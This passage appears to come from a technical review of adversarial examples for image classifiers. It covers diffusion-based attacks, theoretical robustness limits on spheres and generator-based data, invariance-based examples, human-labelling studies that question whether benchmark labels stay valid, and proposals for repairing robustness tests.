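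Diffusion models offer another way to keep images plausible. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) builds the attack into the steps by which a diffusion model turns noise into a picture. After each denoising step, the program slightly changes the unfinished picture to push the classifier towards a wrong label. The change is smaller than the noise level set for that stage, so the next denoising step can remove anything conspicuous. The program can also start from a real photograph. It then uses a map of the regions that most influence the classifier's answer to protect the main object, and makes most of its changes elsewhere.

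Chen and colleagues compared their method with the AC-GAN attack on the face classifier that Song and colleagues had trained.

| | AC-GAN attack | AdvDiffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 91.1% | 99.1% |
| Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| Seconds per image | 23.6 | 12.8 |

Fréchet inception distance compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones, using a network's internal features. The lower value supports the claim that the faces look more natural as a group, but it does not show that each face still belongs to the intended class. The success rates are also hard to compare, because the 91.1% rate includes only images that workers confirmed, while Chen and colleagues judge success by the classifier's answer. A better generator should reduce false alarms, but measuring the reduction requires human checks.

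### Two spheres

If researchers define the data themselves, they know exactly which inputs are legitimate and what the true labels are. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere a point is on. Every point at distance 1 from the centre is legitimate and belongs to the inner sphere, so nobody has to judge whether it is realistic or how to label it.

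They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere, and it made no errors. They then searched for errors by following the gradient from a random point, rescaling the point to its original length after every step to keep it on its sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from the random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

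A simpler network shows how this can happen. It computes $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$, where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation, and classifies the point as "inner" if the total is below 1. It is perfect only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. Suppose that half of the 500 values are 1.1 and half are 0.5, so all of them are outside this range. A typical inner point has its squared length spread evenly over the coordinates, so its total is about 0.8. The total for a typical outer point is about 1.35. The network classifies both correctly because the errors in the weights average out. But an inner point with all its length along a coordinate weighted 1.1 has a total of 1.1 and is misclassified as "outer". With these weights, fewer than one inner point in $10^{30}$ would be misclassified.

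When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its 500 values were outside the correct range. With unlimited training points, it learned a perfect solution, so the errors were not inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attacker, after training on a modest amount of data.

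For a classifier that does make errors, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away they can be. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Reducing errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance.

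This limit comes from the shape of the sphere and may not apply to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits but lies 6.59 away from them on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of digits would therefore allow a network to be much more robust than this one, even without a lower error rate.

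Stutz and colleagues studied pictures more complex than spheres but simpler than photographs. They generated the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, shifted, slanted, scaled and rotated by known amounts. When they attacked these pictures in the usual way and then looked for the nearest picture their process could produce, they almost always got back the original, so the attack had moved almost directly away from the set of legitimate pictures. On-manifold attacks, which could change only the shift, slant, scale and rotation, also worked, but successes were significantly harder to find. As Stutz and colleagues added training pictures, the on-manifold attacks succeeded less often and the ordinary error rate fell too, but the success rate of the usual attacks hardly changed.

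In a 2018 exchange with Paul Christiano, one of the designers of the bird-or-bicycle contest, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted errors on inputs that look typical of the training data. The spheres show that errors can occur on legitimate inputs, each exactly as probable as any other point on its sphere. Whether those inputs look typical depends on what one measures. In the example with weights of 1.1 and 0.5, a misclassified inner point must have more than five-sixths of its squared length in one half of the coordinates, compared with about half for a typical point. This imbalance is obvious if one checks how the length is distributed, but can't be detected from the length alone.

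### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a similar limit for any data that comes from a smooth generator. Each image is $g(z)$, where $z$ is a list of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. Smoothness means that moving $z$ by some distance moves the image by at most $L$ times as much. If no label covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier

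$$\Pr(r \leq \eta) \;\geq\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2},$$

where $r$ is the distance from an image to the nearest generated image with a different label. Setting η to $2L$ shows that at least 83% of images are within $2L$ of a change of label.

The reason is easiest to see with a classifier that uses only the sign of the first number in $z$. That number follows a standard normal distribution, so about 95% of codes are within 2 units of the boundary. Adding more numbers to the code doesn't change this distance, but it moves a typical code farther from the origin, from about 10 units with 100 numbers to about 100 units with 10,000. The change needed to cross the boundary therefore becomes tiny relative to the code's distance from the origin. No other way of dividing the codes into two equally likely classes keeps them farther from the boundary than a flat boundary does.

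Fawzi and colleagues calculated the limit for a generator of CIFAR-10 pictures with 100-number codes. For any classifier, a change of at most 10% of a picture's overall size must be enough to change the label of at least a quarter of the pictures. Real classifiers were much less robust than this limit allows. For one standard network, the corresponding figure was 0.59% when the altered picture had to come from the generator, and 0.02% when it could be anything. Requiring plausibility made the necessary change about 30 times larger, though still small. Adversarial training raised the two figures to 0.83% and 0.20%.

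The theory is still useful when the generator is imperfect. If moving the generated images by an average distance δ would turn them into the real ones, the limit on the average distance to a change of label rises by only δ. However, this higher limit allows any altered image, so it no longer guarantees that the altered image is plausible.

A more basic difficulty with treating the theorem as a limit on resistance to adversarial examples is that it concerns changes of label, not errors. It holds for every classifier, including a perfect one. If most images are close to a point where a perfect classifier changes its label, then a small change can turn most images into pictures of something else. Under the definition of Song and colleagues, a classifier that changes its label there has made no mistake. Fawzi and colleagues accept this consequence, and write that if people's judgements withstand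 small changes, then natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

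## Perturbed images whose true label has changed

If a small change turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another, a good classifier should change its answer. In the usual test of robustness, an attacker alters an image with a known label by up to ε, and any answer except the original label counts as a mistake. This is fair only if no change of that size alters what people see in the image. When researchers asked people to check handwritten digits and small colour photographs, this assumption failed often enough to distort the scores.

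### One label for every nearby image

Testers keep the original label for every altered image because an attack may try thousands of altered versions of each photograph, too many for people to check.

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel of a white "1" on a black background by up to ε = 0.4, where black is 0 and white is 1. The attacker can't add a white stroke but can add grey ones with a brightness of 0.4, which may make the digit look like a "4". A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white erases the grey strokes, so it still returns "1" and passes the test. A classifier that returned "4" would agree with people but fail the test. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows a "1" and a "4" that become identical after this rounding.

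Jacobsen and colleagues call a perturbed image an invariance-based adversarial example when the perturbation changes the label people give it but not the classifier's answer. This is the reverse of a perturbation-based adversarial example.

The same five researchers later tightened the definition in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). The altered image has to stay within ε of the original, because otherwise any "8" that a classifier mistakes for a "3" would count as an altered "3". People also have to see a different digit in it, so an image they would put in a "garbage class" of unreadable images doesn't count.

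### Why a large ε forces mistakes

For a correctly labelled image $x$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people give it a different label. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier that returns the same label for everything within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ must be wrong about at least one image that people can label. Better training can't prevent this error, because the robustness test requires the classifier to give all these images the same label.

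A smaller ε removes the contradiction but leaves many harmless changes outside the limit. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the image by a total distance of 19, but random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that is robust at a distance of 20 has to label the pineapple "goldfinch", while one that is robust only at 18 may misclassify the noisy goldfinch. The same conflict arises in any collection of photographs with small objects, since covering a small object changes few pixels.

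A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. With such a measure and just one labelled example per class, a program could classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

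Even a nearly perfect classifier can make both kinds of error. Jacobsen and colleagues used the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre using all but ten of its coordinates. Its accuracy on random points was close to 100%. An attacker can take a typical point on the inner sphere and stretch only the omitted coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, which moves it by about 0.7. The classifier ignores those coordinates, so its answer stays the same and is now wrong. On the outer sphere, the attacker can instead shrink the other 490 coordinates and stretch the omitted ten, which changes the classifier's answer while keeping the point on the outer sphere. Each attack fails on the sphere where the other works, so someone who tried only attacks that change the classifier's answer would conclude that the inner sphere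 was safe.

### Digits that people read differently

To make invariance-based examples from real digits, Jacobsen and colleagues wrote a program that does not use the target classifier. It compares a test digit, such as an "8", with slightly rotated, shifted, slanted and resized training digits of other classes. It picks the closest one, perhaps a "3", and alters the "8" to resemble it. One version tries to change few pixels but may change each by any amount. It groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and keeps the result that an image generator rates as most likely. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average, and one "3" became a "5" after only 20 changes. The other version may alter every pixel, but by no more than ε.

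Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits used in the study. An altered digit counted as relabelled if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new answer. By that rule, people relabelled 48 of 100 digits in the few-pixel version, kept the original label for 34 and reached no consensus on 18. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3, they relabelled 14 and kept the original label for 74. Both papers report higher headline rates of 55% and 21%, probably because those figures include every digit whose most common answer had changed.

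Tramèr and colleagues then raised the limit to 0.4, and one of them acted as an attacker by altering 50 test digits by hand in an image editor.

| Limit on the change in each pixel | Relabelled, altered by program | Relabelled, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At 0.4, a person can turn most digits into other digits, but the program succeeds with fewer than half of those digits. Its success rate therefore underestimates how many true labels could be changed.

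The next table shows how often classifiers agreed with people on the digits that the program altered and people relabelled. Two of the classifiers use analysis by synthesis, which has one generative model per digit.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | By up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 58% | 14% | 18% |
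| Analysis by synthesis with rounding | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained for changes up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

The version with rounding had scored 60% on the usual test at a limit of 0.4. Here it disagreed with people on 92% of the images within the same limit.

The samples are small. The 33% for the ordinary network is presumably seven of 21 images. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network's labels matched people's on 54% of the few-pixel images and none of the others, which is no better than some robust classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a series of networks trained against changes of increasing size. The larger the changes in training, the less often the network's labels matched people's on relabelled digits. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than one trained without attacks.

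A proof that a network's answer won't change doesn't help if the correct answer has changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof is valid, but it counts the original label as correct even when people would read the altered image as a different digit. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network returned the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people on 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. If a person can alter 88% of digits enough to change their true label within the limit, and the network's answer is fixed for 87%, then at least 75% of digits have a readable altered version within the limit that the network must get wrong.

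A network can keep its answer when the true label changes and still do well on ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial dataset in which one feature, equal to 0.5 or −0.5, determines the true label. A second feature, equal to 1 or −1, is only correlated with the label in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate and withstands any change smaller than 1. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature alters the true label without changing the classifier's answer. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be like the second feature, since it is a fairly good sign of an "8" in that dataset. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

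### The ceiling on CIFAR-10 scores

On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8 levels out of 255 for each colour value, about 3% of the range. This is much stricter than 0.3 or 0.4, and most researchers have assumed that it preserves the label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, after training a network that set a new record. The network was 93.68% accurate on clean photographs and 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

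The attacks fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions, and the people also marked each of their answers as high or low confidence. Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this fairly lenient rule, 727 images were invalid.

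For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same class as the network instead of the original one. These images, which Bartoldson and colleagues call deceptive, clearly show an object of that class, so the network's answer arguably wasn't a mistake. The other invalid images don't clearly show any object.

The average person gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 altered images. If people would also get the other 7,371 right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately measured how robustness improved with more data and larger networks, and predicted from this that the networks' accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited resources. Reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

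The match between the two estimates is suggestive, but both are rough. People did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals, which implies that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the 727 images may therefore have been unclear before the attack. But nobody checked how many of the remaining 7,371 photographs an attacker could alter enough to change the true label. The attacks targeted one network's weaknesses, and a search for images that change people's answers might find many more. A classifier that always agreed with people would fail the usual test on every such photograph, so its score could be below 90%.

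The ranking of classifiers hasn't changed much since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models there for this limit, all published between 2018 and 2024, and describes their scores as accuracy under AutoAttack, with no step for removing invalid images. The record is 2.6 percentage points above the previous one, which is less than the 7.3 points that the invalid images account for.

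### Whether people can serve as the standard

Counting an altered image as invalid because people mislabel it assumes people are right by definition. But people's answers also depend on how long they look and what the experimenter asks.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, showed 38 people altered photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut visual processing short. Participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had changed each pixel value by up to 32 levels out of 255 to fool ten networks at once, with the networks' input blurred to imitate the human eye. People made more errors on these pictures than on the originals. They also made more errors than when the pattern of changes was flipped upside down, so the changes did more than lower the picture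 quality. When neither option was correct, as with an altered airplane in the cat-or-dog test, people chose, more often than chance, the class the attack had targeted.

With more time, the true class was obvious in most cases, so the answers people gave after a brief look show a weakness in fast human vision and are no reason to change the labels. One of the altered cats still looked like a dog after long viewing, and Elsayed and colleagues ask whether the picture now objectively shows a dog or still shows a cat and fools people. They define a mistake by the label of the original photograph. If the true label is instead whatever careful people see, the picture's true label is now "dog", and by definition no image can fool careful people.

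In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found image changes whose effect on people didn't fade with slightly longer viewing. They showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Each picture had about 150,000 colour values, and the attack could change it by a total distance of 30, or about 20 levels per value if spread evenly. Two unrelated photographs are typically 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not affect what people see.

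Changes designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes of the same size designed to fool an adversarially trained network made about 90% of answers differ from the original class. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. (People could not answer "none of these", so some may have picked the least bad option.)

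This helps explain why invalid images are becoming a larger problem. An attacker can fool a weak network with patterns that mean nothing to people and leave the true label unchanged, but often has to draw something that resembles another class to fool a robust network. As the classifiers on a leaderboard improve, people may agree with a larger share of their remaining "errors".

However, robust classifiers don't always classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier labelled a picture "lion" and the other labelled it "race car". Ten people chose between the two labels for each picture. The four classifiers tested matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time,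 while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The two classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because exactly one of them agrees with each choice. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. People are therefore consistent enough to be a useful standard on such pictures, and none of these classifiers could replace them. But the people too had only two options and could not reject a picture.

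The lack of a "none" option matters even more for fooling images. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the patterned images that artificial evolution had produced, and asked which of two labels a machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another version, people saw the question "What is this?" with all 48 labels, and chose the machine's label more often than chance for 81% of the images. They even did better than chance at matching labels to images that looked like television static.

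These results don't show that the machine's labels were right. A person can guess that a machine would label a pattern of red stitching "baseball" without believing that it shows a baseball. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran five more experiments. They found that agreement between people and machines was much weaker than the original paper had suggested, and that it depended on the choice of images and the design of the test. For some well-known methods of making fooling images, they found no agreement.

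People are a workable standard if they have enough time, are asked what the image shows, and may say that it shows nothing on the list. None of the experiments with people described here met all three conditions. The CIFAR-10 experiment came closest, since the labellers worked at their own pace and could mark low confidence, but they still had to pick a class.

### Images that nobody can tell apart

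Even ideal judges can't settle every case, because some images differ by less than anyone can see. Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, calls two such inputs Doppelgängers. If a classifier gives them different labels, both are adversarial Doppelgängers. The definition depends on whether a person can tell the inputs apart, not on a fixed distance ε.

People may be unable to tell image A from B, or B from C, and still be able to tell A from C. Suppose they notice a difference in brightness only if it is at least 5%. They can't tell a brightness of 100 from 104, or 104 from 108, but they can tell 100 from 108. Brightness can go from 100 to 200 in fifteen steps of less than 5% each. However it is trained, a classifier that labels 100 "dark" and 200 "bright" must change its label at at least one of these steps, and so give different labels to two inputs that look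 the same.

Kamberov proves a general version. Two inputs belong to the same group if a chain of Doppelgängers connects them. If there are at least as many groups as labels, some classifier uses every label and has no adversarial Doppelgängers, but if there are more labels than groups, no such classifier exists. With three groups and four labels, for example, at least one group must contain inputs with different labels, so the chain connecting those inputs must include a step where the label changes. Kamberov calls a classification problem with more labels than groups not well defined.

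Any classifier that must label every possible grid of pixels, and uses two or more labels, has adversarial Doppelgängers. Anyone can turn a 32×32 photograph of a cat into one of a dog by changing one colour value by one level at a time, which takes at most 783,360 steps. Nobody could see any single step, so all of pixel space is one group. But most of the images along the way are blends that show neither animal clearly, so a change of label there need not be a mistake about any recognisable picture. The theorem doesn't establish whether the clear pictures of cats and dogs also form one group.

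A classifier can avoid giving contradictory labels to images that look the same by abstaining on some inputs. In the brightness example, it could return "dark" up to 130, "bright" from 150, and abstain in between, so that no input it labels "dark" looks the same as one it labels "bright". The theorem doesn't treat abstention separately, because Kamberov counts every output as a label and warns that adding one for unfamiliar data can create new Doppelgängers. The output still changes abruptly at 130, but for most uses, withholding an answer on one of two identical-looking images does less harm than giving them contradictory labels.

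### Repairing the test

The simplest fix is to lower the limit ε. On digits, a person editing images by hand could change the true label of 88% of them with a limit of 0.4, but only 26% with a limit of 0.3. But no single limit suits every image. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to turn into each other than others, so a limit low enough for the easiest pairs would rule out many harmless changes to the rest. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 levels reliably fooled people, and Bartoldson and colleagues examined images that show even 8 levels can be too many. A smaller limit also makes the test less useful, since real attackers have no reason to stay within it.

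Human filtering keeps the limit and has people check the images that fool the classifier. Only successful attacks need checking, but each classifier has its own set of them. The top-ranked classifier on RobustBench has 2,629 failures, which would take 7,887 judgements with three people checking each image. Every lower-ranked classifier has more failures, so checking all 98 classifiers would take over 770,000 judgements. The judges also need a voting rule, and a unanimous rule like the contest's would reject far more images than the rule used for CIFAR-10.

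Once people have identified the invalid images, the tester can drop them. Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 photographs that the attack had made invalid, which raised their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Dropping the photographs can overstate the classifier's robustness, because an attacker who produced an invalid image could go back to the same photograph and look for another error. The network's score on the original 10,000 photographs would be 73.71% if the attacker always found one and 80.98% if the attacker never did. Measuring the actual score requires an attack that produces valid images, which Bartoldson and colleagues recommend developing. They also have preliminary evidence that adversarial training creates invalid images, in which case the network is learning from wrong labels.

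Dropping images also hides how a classifier behaves on ambiguous ones. A label distribution, which records how many people chose each label, lets the test keep them. If six people in ten see a dog and four see a cat, a classifier that is 99% confident in either answer is overconfident, and one that gives 60% to dog and 40% to cat matches the human responses. Label distributions also suit long chains of similar images, because the share of people who see a dog can fall gradually along the chain, whereas a single label has to change at some step.

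Gaziv and colleagues designed their experiment to estimate such distributions, and Reznik and colleagues compared the strength of each classifier's preference with how confident people were. The two corresponded weakly for two of the four classifiers and did not correspond for the other two. The main drawback is that this method needs many judges. With ten people per image, as in that study, an even split between two labels has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a tester could not reliably tell an image that 60% of people would call a dog from one that 45% would.
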